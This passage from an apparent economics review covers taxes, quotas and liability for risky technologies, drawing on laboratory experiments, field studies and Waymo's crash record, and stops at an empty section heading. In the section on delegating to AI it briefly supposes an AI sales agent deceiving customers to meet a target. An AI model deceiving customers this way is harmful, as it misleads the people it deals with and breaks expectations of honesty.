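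Gans recommends prices over bans because people can abandon a harmful technology and improving it can make up for moderate harm. The preference for liability over taxes depends on the state being allowed to tax only proven harm and on firms estimating unproven harm correctly. Guerreiro and colleagues drop the assumption about firms.

In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, disagreement makes liability fail, but it makes a limit better than a tax only if the tax rate is flat or the developer cannot pay. The trial is useful only because the state can withdraw the system afterwards. If a release is permanent, their rule is to allow it when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and to forbid it otherwise.

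Koh and Sanguanmoo arrive at a hard limit because they judge each policy by its worst case when nobody knows what the developer will learn. Irreversibility makes mistakes more serious, because a developer who goes too far cannot go back after getting bad news.

A robotaxi company can take its cars off the road within hours, and it learns mainly by driving, so Gans's assumptions fit it fairly well. They fit much less well for an AI model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Anthropic's Mythos model was somewhere in between, because Anthropic could cut off a partner's access at any time, but people would still know about any security flaws the model had already found.

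## Laboratory experiments on taxes, quotas and liability

All the models so far assume that people respond to a tax, a limit or the threat of damages in whatever way best serves their own interests. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories, where they set how much each choice is worth and how much harm it does, so they can calculate how far participants fall short of the best result.

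### A market in which every trade hurts everyone

Plott (1983), in *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets*, had students trade an imaginary good in eight sessions, each with six buyers and six sellers. He paid buyers a set amount for each unit they bought and charged sellers a set cost for each unit they sold. Buyers kept the set amount minus the price they agreed on, sellers kept the price minus their cost, and both earned an extra 5 cents a trade. Every trade also reduced the earnings of all twelve students. In a busy market, one more trade cost each of them about 4 cents, or 48 cents in total. The group would have earned the most from 13 trades a round, but in theory they would make 24 if everyone ignored the harm to others.

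In both sessions without a policy, the students made 24 trades in the last round, although they could see what the trades were costing them. Plott ran two sessions with each of three policies. The first was a flat tax on sellers of about 35 cents a unit, equal to the marginal harm at 13 trades, with the expected revenue returned to the students in fixed payments. The second was a quantity limit, which Plott called a standard, that ended each round after 13 trades. Under the third, sellers needed a licence for each unit, and the students could trade the 13 licences among themselves.

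| Policy | Average share of possible earnings after the first two rounds |
|---|---|
| None | −44.5% |
| Limit of 13 trades, first come, first served | 34.4% |
| Flat tax | 93.3% |
| 13 tradable licences | 98.3% |

The negative figure means the trades did more harm than they were worth. The limit produced the right number of trades, but often between the wrong people. Everyone rushed to trade before the 13 places ran out, and Plott broke ties at random, so a seller with high costs could take a place from one with low costs. Tradable licences avoid this, but they could have achieved at most 46 percent if Plott had forbidden people to trade them.

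A city that gave robotaxi permits to the first companies to apply and banned resale would risk the same kind of loss. The size of the loss depends on the market. Plott warns that, at the best outcome, several traders in his market would have missed out by only a few cents, and that each of them might take a place from someone with more to gain.

Licences did slightly better than the tax, but this is weak evidence that they work better. Many of the students who traded licences had taken part in market experiments before, while those who faced the tax had not. By the last round, the taxed markets had reached 97 and 98 percent.

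Plott knew the best outcome when he set the tax and the limits, so his results don't address Weitzman's question of which policy does less damage when the state sets the tax or limit at the wrong level.

Plott also compared participants' earnings under each policy. If they had voted for whichever policy paid them more, the limit would have beaten licences by 6 to 5 and tied with the tax at 6 to 6, even though the limit wasted the most. A few people bore much of its cost. One buyer earned $1.98 and $1.70 a round towards the end of the sessions without a policy, but only 27 cents in one of the sessions with the limit. Boyd attributes the rarity of pollution taxes partly to how much firms have to pay, but in Plott's markets the participants got the expected revenue back and the tax still had no majority over the limit.

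### Care under strict liability and negligence

Shavell's theory predicts that people take the same care under strict liability as under negligence if courts set the negligence standard at the best level. Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, tested this over 35 rounds in which participants chose how much to spend on care from a wide range of amounts. Under negligence, participants kept to the standard when it was at the best level or not far above. Under strict liability, they spent too much in the early rounds and too little towards the end.

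Negligence may have worked better because it gave people a figure to aim for, whereas under strict liability they had to work one out themselves. That advantage would disappear if the court did not know the right figure, which is when strict liability is most useful.

An accident in that experiment cost the injurer money but hurt nobody else. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) describes those results and reports a new experiment that had real victims and included sessions without liability. The researchers recruited 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany. In each of six sessions, the 30 students who did best at adding numbers earned the right to continue.

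An injurer started with 40 units of money, worth about €6.70. In each of five rounds, the injurer had a 5 percent chance of causing an accident and could pay 1 unit to cut it to 1 percent. An accident cost another student everything that student had, which was 30 units in some sessions and 50 in others. All the students made decisions as injurers and learned only afterwards which of them were victims. They then played five more rounds in the same way.

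Under strict liability, the injurer had to compensate the victim up to the amount of money the injurer had. Under negligence, the injurer owed compensation only if they had not paid for the precaution in that round. The table shows how often, on average, students paid for the precaution.

| Rule | Prediction | Victim has 30 units | Victim has 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% |
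| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% |

Liability made students more careful, but by much less than the model predicted. The difference between strict liability and negligence was small enough to be due to chance.

Under either liability rule, it also made no clear difference whether the injurer could pay for all the harm. The model predicts this for the amounts used, so the result does not show that judgment-proof firms are not a problem. An injurer who could not fully compensate a victim still had at least 35 units to lose. The precaution cost 1 unit and reduced the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, which saved the injurer at least 1.4 units in expected damages. Under strict liability, the precaution stops being worthwhile only when the injurer has less than 25 units to lose.

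These injurers could always pay at least 70 percent of the harm, whereas a developer with $1 billion could pay only 10 percent of a $10 billion harm. A student in the developer's position would have 5 units, and the precaution would save only 0.2 units. The experiment also did not test Ramakrishnan's view that negligence works better when an injurer might go bankrupt. With these probabilities, the two rules should lead to different choices only for injurers with 20 to 25 units, who would gain from buying the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability.

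Students often paid for the precaution even when they had no financial reason to. Those who described themselves as more selfish paid for it less often when there was no liability, but there was no clear difference with liability. Angelova and colleagues conclude that liability mainly changed the behaviour of the more selfish students. A company that cares only about profit may therefore respond to liability more strongly than the averages in the table suggest.

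Liability may also change how much people care about others. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Law and Norms*, found that people gave more weight to the uncompensated harm they did to others when a liability rule was in force, even if the rule was too weak to deter them. Some evidence suggested that this effect was stronger under strict liability than under negligence.

### Paying the victim or paying the public

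Shavell's proposal that damages for collisions between driverless cars should go to the state assumes that injurers don't mind who receives their money. Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, tested this in Bonn with 308 participants, half of them injurers and half victims. Each injurer had 750 points, worth €15, and could spend up to 240 of them on care. An accident was certain if the injurer spent nothing, 60 percent likely if they spent 60 points, and 20 percent likely if they spent 240. An accident cost the victim 300 points. Depending on the rule, the injurer then paid nothing, paid the victim 270 points, or paid a 270-point fine that went to a charity. Each injurer faced two of the three rules and made one choice under each.

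Spending 60 points on care would have minimised the total cost of care and accidents. An injurer who cared only about money would have spent 45 under either damages or the fine. Injurers spent an average of 125 points under damages, 99 under the fine and 49 when they owed nothing. The extra care added little to the expected total cost, which is 249 points when an injurer spends 120 and 240 when an injurer spends 60. When injurers owed nothing, 34 percent of them took no care at all, which raised the expected total cost to 300 points in each case, even though the average of 49 was close to the best level.

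The charity seems to have caused the difference between damages and the fine. When Baumann and colleagues shared the fines among all the participants instead, 55 injurers spent an average of 116 points under the fine and 106 under damages, a difference that could be due to chance. An online version with 83 injurers, in which the fines went back to the experimenters, also found no clear difference. People apparently worry less about an accident if the money will go to a good cause. Shavell's rule should therefore encourage about as much care as ordinary damages if the state treats the payments as general revenue, but perhaps less if it sets them aside for a cause that injurers admire.

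Participants still thought that the victim should get the money. When Baumann and colleagues asked how morally appropriate each rule was on a scale from 0 to 5, compensating the victim scored 4.35, paying a fine that benefits the public scored 2.33, and paying nothing scored 0.52. This supports Wagner's doubt that lawmakers would adopt Shavell's rule.

Compensating victims may also make people more willing to engage in harmful activities. In a questionnaire by Feldman and Teichman (2008), which Baumann and colleagues discuss, people said they would be more willing to produce a harmful fertiliser if the payment went to the injured party rather than the state, perhaps because they saw compensation as the price of doing harm. The questionnaire asked whether people would engage in the activity, while the Bonn experiment measured how much care they took, so both results could be right. However,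 the questionnaire's respondents had no money at stake.

### Risks that nobody can state

In the Jena and Bonn experiments, participants knew how dangerous each choice was. The students in Jena had an on-screen calculator that gave the chance of an accident over the remaining rounds. The results show that people with this information take more care when they will have to pay for accidents, although they can take far more or less care than the models predict. Neither experiment tested a tax on expected harm, because injurers paid only after an accident. Plott's traders paid their tax on every sale, but the harm from each sale was certain.

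The students in the Jena experiment were told the accident probabilities. A company releasing a new kind of AI agent does not know them, and may not be able to learn them quickly from experience. A student who never bought the precaution had a 77 percent chance of getting through five rounds without an accident, compared with 95 percent for one who always bought it. Most students would therefore have had no accident either way, and if the experimenters had kept the probabilities secret, those students could not have told from their own results whether the precaution was worth its cost.

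The students also learned how many accidents happened in a group of 14 others, which would have helped. If none of the 14 took the precaution, about three of them would have an accident within five rounds, compared with fewer than one on average if all of them always took it.

A firm can also run tests, hire specialists and buy insurance, none of which the students could do. These experiments therefore cannot show how much liability would lead a firm to investigate an unknown danger.

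### Delegating to AI

Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews experiments from 2020 to 2026, mostly with money at stake, in which people dealt with algorithms or AI systems. None of the studies in its accountability section compares liability rules, but several examine whether people use AI to avoid blame. In Hüholt and Szech (2026), participants faced moral choices that affected real donations, and they delegated these choices more often to an AI than to another person. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022), people who had delegated a task were treated more leniently after a bad result if a machine had failed than if a person had.

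Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to seek dishonest behaviour from an AI if they could train it with examples or give it a goal, because this left their intentions unclear. A company that gives an AI agent a sales target and lets it choose the methods could also deny that it wanted the agent to deceive customers. That ambiguity might reduce what the company pays if courts look for fault, but it should matter less under strict liability.

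Feeling responsible can also make people too wary of AI. Irlenbusch reports that Allen and Choudhury (2022) found experienced workers more reluctant to use an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences if it was wrong. A rule that makes users pay for an AI system's mistakes might therefore lead them to ignore good advice as well as check bad advice.

Other experiments study the people who would decide such cases. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors each considered two cases of harm involving generative AI. They first judged whether the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system were at fault. After learning that the AI system was not a legal person, they had to divide the fault among the victim, the deployer and the user.

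The mock jurors worked under one of two rules for cases with several defendants. Under joint and several liability, a deployer that is partly at fault can owe the whole loss if the user has no money. Under a modified rule, it owes the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches 51 percent. Suppose a blameless victim loses $100,000 and the user has no money. Under the modified rule, a deployer that is 50 percent at fault pays $50,000, while one that is 51 percent at fault pays $100,000. The study found that mock jurors respond to such thresholds, which would make it hard for a deployer to predict what it will owe. In the model by Kolstad and his co-authors, this kind of uncertainty can lead firms to take too much or too little care.

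Jurors may also judge driverless cars differently from human drivers. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* was a registered experiment with 6,200 participants that ended in March 2026. It was designed to test for this difference, and to test whether telling people that the law aims to prevent accidents changes their judgments.

An experiment at Clemson University in the United States, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), comes closer to the choice facing a user of AI. Participants count objects in images, with or without an AI recommendation, and the researchers study how financial penalties for wrong answers affect reliance on the recommendation. Because the user always bears the penalty, the experiment cannot test the prediction by De Chiara and colleagues that users will stop checking an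 AI system's advice if its developer is liable for the harm.

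## Field evidence from driving, oil wells, fuel tanks and medical devices

Outside the laboratory, economists have also measured how people and firms respond to liability, insurance and charges, usually by comparing places where a law changed with places where it did not. They studied human drivers, oil producers, factories, fuel tanks and medical devices, so some results apply to autonomous systems better than others.

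### The cost of one more driver

Shavell argued for paying damages to the state because two drivers who collide otherwise leave part of the cost of their trips unpaid. This is true even if one ran a red light and the other did nothing wrong, because the crash would not have happened if either had stayed at home. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2006) estimated this unpaid cost for American roads.

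In their simplest model, a driver's expected accident cost for a year is

*r = c₁ + c₂D*

where *D* is traffic density, the number of vehicles that pass a point on a typical lane in a year. Crashes involving one car account for *c₁*, and crashes between two cars account for *c₂D*. One more car raises *D* very slightly, but it raises the expected cost for every other driver, and those small increases add up to about *c₂D* a year. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic estimated *c₂* from insurers' costs in the 50 states between 1987 and 1995. They checked whether costs rose faster in states where density rose faster, allowing for national trends and for differences in weather, alcohol consumption and hospital prices.

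The table gives their results for four states in 1996, with one standard error after each estimate. Their preferred model adds a term in *D*² and measures costs per mile instead of per car.

| State | Vehicles per lane per day | Average insurance premium | Yearly cost of one more driver to others, simplest model | Same cost, preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 105 | $363 | $110 ± 52 | $10 ± 41 |
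| Kentucky | 770 | $604 | $561 ± 266 | $581 ± 302 |
| California | 2,000 | $744 | $1,725 ± 817 | $3,239 ± 1,068 |
| New Jersey | 2,200 | $1,091 | $1,619 ± 767 | $3,250 ± 1,065 |

In California, each additional driver cost others at least twice as much as the average driver paid for insurance. The estimates are imprecise. In the simplest model, the 95 percent range for this cost runs from about $120 to $3,330.

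A corrective tax at the preferred rates would have raised $66 billion a year in California and $220 billion nationally if people had kept driving as much. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic would rather tax insurance premiums than petrol, because dangerous drivers already pay higher premiums. In California, the tax would be roughly 200 to 400 percent of the premium. They expect Americans to reject any such tax, and suggest requiring insurers to charge by the mile instead. At the time, the insurer State Farm typically gave a 15 percent discount to people who drove less than 7,500 miles a year, although those people averaged 3,600 miles and everyone else averaged 13,000. An insurer that charges by the mile bears the whole cost of checking mileage, but much of the benefit goes to other insurers, whose customers have fewer crashes. Checking would cost far less for a robotaxi, which records its mileage anyway.

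The study's main weakness is its dependence on a statistical correction. Without it, a direct comparison of density and insurers' costs gives a *c₂* less than a third as large. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic think errors in the mileage data bias that figure towards zero, so they predict density from the numbers of licensed drivers and registered vehicles. If those numbers grew along with something else that raised insurers' costs, the corrected estimate is too high. But the figures leave out traffic delays and injuries that insurance does not cover. Including the uninsured losses could make the cost about 3.5 times as large.

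### When extra traffic makes a road safer

More cars can also slow traffic, which makes crashes less severe. Tang and van Ommeren (2022), in *Accident externality of driving*, studied the London congestion charge, which began in February 2003 and charged drivers £5 a day to enter 21 square kilometres of the city centre. They compared areas inside and outside the zone, all within 2.5 kilometres of its boundary, before and after the charge began. Traffic in the zone fell by 9.4 percent and accidents by 6.0 percent. Serious injuries and deaths rose by 6.5 percent, probably because the remaining cars went faster, although the rise could be due to chance.

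Tang and van Ommeren conclude that an extra kilometre driven in central London makes other people safer, by an amount worth about 16 pence. If so, a toll there should be lower than congestion alone would justify. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest for the total number of accidents. An extra car makes others safer only if accidents rise by less than 1 percent when traffic rises by 1 percent. Tang and van Ommeren estimate a rise of 0.64 percent and call it significantly below 1, but the standard error is 0.30, so the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors below 1. Their estimate for serious injuries and deaths is more than three standard errors below 1. However, they also cite a 2016 study by Green and colleagues, which compared London with 20 other British cities and found that London's congestion charge reduced accidents by 35 percent and serious injuries by 25 percent. Tang and van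 Ommeren suspect that a change in the mix of vehicles caused part of that fall, since motorcycles and bicycles did not have to pay.

They also give Edlin and Karaca-Mandic's range for California as about $1,725 to $2,150, well below the published maximum of $3,239. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic published a correction, *Erratum* (2007), so the higher figure calls for some caution.

A study of Israeli roads outside cities suggests that the danger each car adds for others depends on how busy the road is. Many religious Jews do not drive on the Sabbath, so traffic drops sharply when it begins on Friday and rises when it ends on Saturday evening. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research-results service, Romem and Shurtz found that 10 percent more traffic made severe accidents 7 percent more likely around the start of the Sabbath and 20 percent more likely around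 its end. Accidents rose faster than traffic only around the end, so only then did each car make the road more dangerous for others. Romem and Shurtz suggest that this happens only when traffic is heavy, though darkness at the end of the Sabbath could also explain some of the difference. The effect of traffic was more than three times as large on roads already known to be dangerous.

An extra vehicle on the road can contribute to crashes it isn't involved in. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Chu, in *The Accident Externality from Trucking*, found that each additional truck on American roads increased collisions between cars at an even higher rate than collisions with trucks. One truck driving in a postal district for a year added $0.48 to the annual premium of each new insurance customer there. Across 10,000 such customers, that would come to $4,800 a year. No court would make the owner of a truck,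 driverless or not, pay for a crash between two cars that the truck never touched, but a tax could cover that harm.

A robotaxi adds to traffic like any other car, and a human driver can run into it no matter how well it drives. The American estimates therefore support charging for robotaxi miles in busy places, but they are a poor guide to the rate because they describe average human drivers in the 1990s. A robotaxi trip that replaces a private car trip adds only the miles the robotaxi drives empty.

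The estimates also help answer Weitzman's question of how steeply marginal harm rises. In the simplest model, the cost that one more driver imposes is proportional to traffic density. A fleet that added 1 percent to California's traffic would raise that cost only from $1,725 to about $1,742. Marginal harm from ordinary crashes is therefore nearly constant over the range that one fleet controls, so a flat tax should work well.

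### Traffic deaths after states limited drivers' liability

In the early 1970s, many American states adopted no-fault laws, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only if their injuries are serious enough. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) uses data from 1970 to 1998 to examine whether drivers became less careful. Most of these states made insurance compulsory at the same time, which could also affect driving, so the paper compares them with states that had compulsory insurance but not no-fault.

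No-fault laws raised traffic deaths by an estimated 6 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 9 percent. Applied to the whole country, that increase would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year. Deaths also rose more in states that set a higher bar for lawsuits, as expected if the loss of liability caused the increase.

The result is less certain than it looks, because states chose whether to adopt no-fault, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways that affected deaths over three decades. Cohen and Dehejia checked whether a recent rise in deaths made a state more likely to change its law, and found no sign that it did. But when they used only the years close to each change, the estimate fell to about 2 percent and could have been due to chance. Earlier, Landes had found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, but Zador and Lund repeated the analysis four years later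 with more data and found the opposite.

Cohen and Dehejia also studied compulsory insurance by itself. It reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13 percent. They estimate that each percentage-point drop in that share raised deaths by 2 percent, presumably because newly insured drivers had less to lose from a crash. This fits Shavell's finding that compulsory insurance makes people less careful when insurers cannot observe how careful they are. However, in a larger sample that included earlier years, deaths did not clearly change after states made insurance compulsory. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, now illegally, offset the effect by driving more carefully. A later study, *On the Road Again*, used data from 1982 to 2006 and found more deaths in states that required drivers to buy more cover.

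If liability did make drivers more careful, it did so even though they already had a reason to be careful, since a crash could kill them. The managers of a robotaxi firm are not in the car, so damages may make up a larger share of their reasons to be careful. They also compare costs and decide in advance how the whole fleet drives, which is closer to what the theory assumes than how a tired person pays attention at a junction. But a firm also has much more reason than ordinary drivers to protect its reputation and its permit, and that reason would remain if the law limited its liability.

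### Oil producers that have to guarantee their cleanup costs

The oil industry gives better evidence than the Jena experiment about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Many American wells belong to small companies, which can go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with leaks and abandoned wells.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 Texas law that required producers to buy a bond or similar insurance against such costs. According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, insurers set the price based on a company's safety record and its ability to pay for damage. Boomhower compared small producers, which before the law could escape their debts through bankruptcy, with large ones, which mostly could not.

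After the law took effect, small producers' environmental records improved substantially and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than it was worth. The theory predicts both changes for judgment-proof firms. The main threat to this conclusion is that something else, such as a change in oil prices, could have affected small producers differently from larger ones at the same time.

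A bond helps only to the extent that it covers the cost of plugging a company's wells. In Texas, the size of the bond depends on how many wells the company has. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reported that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in 2020 and that many wells were then abandoned. A campaign group told the Observer that taxpayers would have to pay to plug them.

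Companies may also sell their liabilities to someone who will never pay them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, point out that a well can be sold because the buyer runs it more efficiently or because the buyer has too little money to be made to clean it up. Suppose a well will yield $1 million more in oil and then cost $1.5 million to plug. It is worth nothing to a company that will have to plug it, but up to $1 million to one that expects to be bankrupt by then. An AI developer could sell a risky system to a company with few assets for the same reason. A bond would prevent this if the law required every new owner to have one.

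The Texas result suggests that compulsory insurance could work for robotaxi firms, since insurers can study their crash records. It is weaker evidence about AI catastrophes. Insurers in Texas could estimate costs from a long history of leaks and abandoned wells, and larger companies were ready to take over the work. If insurers refused to cover any AI developer, production could not move to a safer one.

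### Parent companies shielded from their subsidiaries' debts

A large company can make part of its business judgment-proof by putting it in a subsidiary. The US Supreme Court made this easier in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about the federal law on cleaning up contaminated land. Before the ruling, some regional appeals courts had been more willing than others to make parent companies pay for a subsidiary's pollution. The ruling gave parents more protection in those regions and changed little elsewhere, so Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries in the two groups of regions.

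Toxic emissions from the newly shielded subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances, which would be least able to pay for a cleanup themselves. Factories spent less on controlling pollution, and Akey and Appel found no evidence that production increased. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, puts the drop in pollution control during production at 15 to 17 percent.

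Other changes to industry in the affected regions after 1998 could make the comparison misleading, but they would not easily explain why the effect was larger among weaker subsidiaries. A regional trend would have to affect mainly the companies that could not pay.

Of these studies, this one is probably the closest to an AI developer's situation. A large technology company could put a robotaxi fleet or a risky AI agent in a subsidiary with little money, and the result suggests that it would then spend less on safety. The size of the effect may be different for AI, because a factory that spends less on pollution control still has to obey other environmental rules, while a new kind of AI agent may face few other rules.

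### Private insurance for fuel tanks

Petrol stations keep fuel in underground tanks, which can leak into soil and groundwater. Many American states run funds that pay for the cleanup. A fund that charges the same for old and new tanks gives owners little reason to replace old ones. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines what happened when Michigan closed its fund and owners had to buy private insurance.

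Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced those tanks before they leaked. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* gives an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak, which puts the total saving at around $400 million.

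The estimate rests on one state, so anything else that changed in Michigan at the same time could have affected it. Some of the fall could also be in reported leaks instead of actual ones, because an owner with a state fund to pay for the cleanup has good reason to report a leak, while one who fears a higher premium may prefer not to look for it.

Insurance may also work where other methods fail. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue that fines after a leak do not deter small owners who can go bankrupt, and that owners may ignore rules to manage the risk. An insurer collects its premium before any leak and can refuse to cover an owner who won't replace a bad tank.

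Premiums worked in Michigan because insurers could find out a tank's age and type, and leaks were common enough for them to learn which tanks were dangerous. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States had 6,300 new leaks each year. Robotaxi collisions are also common enough for insurers to learn from, and ordinary mistakes by AI agents may soon be. Insurers have no similar record for the rare catastrophes that Trout wants them to cover.

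### Liability and new medical devices

Liability may also keep useful products off the market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied companies that supplied polymers to the makers of medical implants. These suppliers suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits over implants that other companies had designed. The paper compared innovation in the affected fields with innovation elsewhere, before and after the change. Innovation in implants fell substantially, while suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

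This matters for AI because many companies build products on models bought from a few developers. Suppose a developer earns $1 million a year from medical device makers and has a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay $500 million because a device failed. Its expected damages are $5 million a year, so it will stop selling to device makers unless they pay at least five times as much. Making the developer liable would still be useful if it could have prevented the failure cheaply, but if only the device maker could have prevented it, the developer's liability would remove products from the market without making devices safer.

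The study does not show that society lost from the fall in innovation, since some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous. The comparison also assumes that innovation in implants would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the other fields. A wave of lawsuits over failed implants could have deterred patients and doctors as well as suppliers, which would have discouraged new designs even if the law had protected suppliers.

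Newer work suggests the damage may be narrower. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) combined records of lawsuits with data on new products from leading medical device firms. After lawsuits over one type of device, the sued firms and their competitors introduced fewer new devices of that type. The study found no such decline for other types of device and no fall in the firms' patenting. But lawsuits tend to follow failures, so some firms may have held back because they learned the devices were harder to make safe than they had thought. A lawsuit over one robotaxi company's software could similarly slow its rivals' launches without reducing research on driverless cars.

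### Taxes compared with limits

None of these studies compares a tax with a quantity limit for the same accident risk. London's charge comes closest to a test of a tax, but nobody capped traffic in a similar district at the same time. A fair test would need two similar districts, one with a charge and one with a cap, and data on how many trips people gave up and which ones. The choice of trips could matter a great deal, as the choice of trades did in Plott's laboratory markets.

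In the pollution study, the shielded factories polluted more without producing more, so capping production at the old level would not have stopped the increase. A charge on emissions would have made the extra pollution expensive, provided the subsidiaries had the money to pay.

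## Crash records, insurance claims and AI safety tests

A regulator who wants to tax or cap robotaxi miles, or set a safety standard, has to find out how dangerous robotaxis are, whereas a court in a liability case only has to establish what happened in one accident. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough that regulators can use their crash record to answer some of the main questions about them. AI agents have no comparable record, so regulators depend on laboratory tests and on what developers let outsiders see.

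### Miles needed to show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record showed that they were safe. Let *R* be the chance of a death per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*Rn*) when *R* is small. To be confident at level *C* that the true rate is below *R*, a regulator needs a clean record so long that a fleet with the rate *R* would have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of achieving it. That gives

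*n = −ln(1 − C) / R.*

At 95 percent confidence, the numerator is about 3, so the fleet has to drive the distance over which human drivers would cause three deaths on average. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale.

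The formula applies only if nobody dies. After one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to show the same thing, and after two, about 578 million. Even then, the regulator knows only that the rate is below the human one. That may be enough to decide whether to allow the cars, but a corrective tax requires an estimate of the rate itself. Estimating it to within 20 percent requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

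Injuries and insurance claims are much more common than deaths, so we can draw conclusions from them sooner. The table shows the formula's results for each. The human injury rates come from Waymo's safety pages, and the human claim rates come from a study that Waymo (2024) published with the insurer Swiss Re.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
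| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Insurance claim for an injury | 1.03 | 2.9 million |
| Insurance claim for property damage | 3.1 | 1 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

But the quicker answers are about different harms. A car that rarely bumps into anything could still very occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while travelling at 40 miles an hour.

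### What a software update does to old evidence

A robotaxi company may replace its software several times before it has driven 275 million miles, and the regulator's data from before each update describe a version no longer in use. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and keeps each version for six weeks, each version covers 24 million miles. That is enough to show whether a version causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, who would have about five serious crashes over that distance. It is far too little to compare deaths, because human drivers would cause only about 0.26.

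The old version's miles are weaker evidence of the new version's safety when the update was more likely to make the car worse. Suppose the old version was as deadly as a human driver, and engineers see a 10 percent chance that the new one is three times as deadly. If the new version then drives its 24 million miles without killing anyone, the probability that it is the more dangerous one falls only to about 6 percent, so most of the regulator's confidence has to come from what the company did before the release.

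A researcher responds to Kalra and Paddock in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. He argues that nobody would put a car on the road without already having some reason to trust it, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that trust. He and his colleagues have extended the calculation to cover changes to the car or to how people use it, but they still find that strong claims are hard to prove.

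### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. This doesn't settle how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a difference in deaths alone to be statistically significant, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries and gives no separate rate. Its published figures imply that its cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

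The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The ranges are calculated from these counts with the human figure treated as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crash count.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
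| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury, at an intersection with another vehicle | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Any injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Any injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

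Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, the type of crash in which it improved least on human drivers. Waymo does not say who was at fault in any of its crashes because it considers fault a legal question. If other drivers mostly ran into the back of its cars, better software could prevent only some of these crashes, perhaps by braking less suddenly.

The results have been fairly steady. Waymo reported crash reductions of 92 percent for pedestrians, 82 percent for cyclists and 96 percent at intersections over its first 56.7 million miles. Updates since then have evidently not made the cars much worse on average, although a fault in a rare situation, such as meeting a stopped school bus, may not show up in an average.

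Results for single cities can be much weaker than they look. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, and about 15 percent of the time they would have had none by chance. The evidence on less serious crashes in Atlanta is stronger, because Waymo found in an earlier update that its cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes there over 5.4 million miles, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

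Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have 0.67 and 0.56. Across Waymo's five areas, its highest rate is less than twice its lowest. Shavell's objection to taxing every mile at the same rate is therefore weaker for these cars than for human drivers, at least between cities. The figures don't show how much the danger varies between streets in the same city.

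### How fair the human benchmark is

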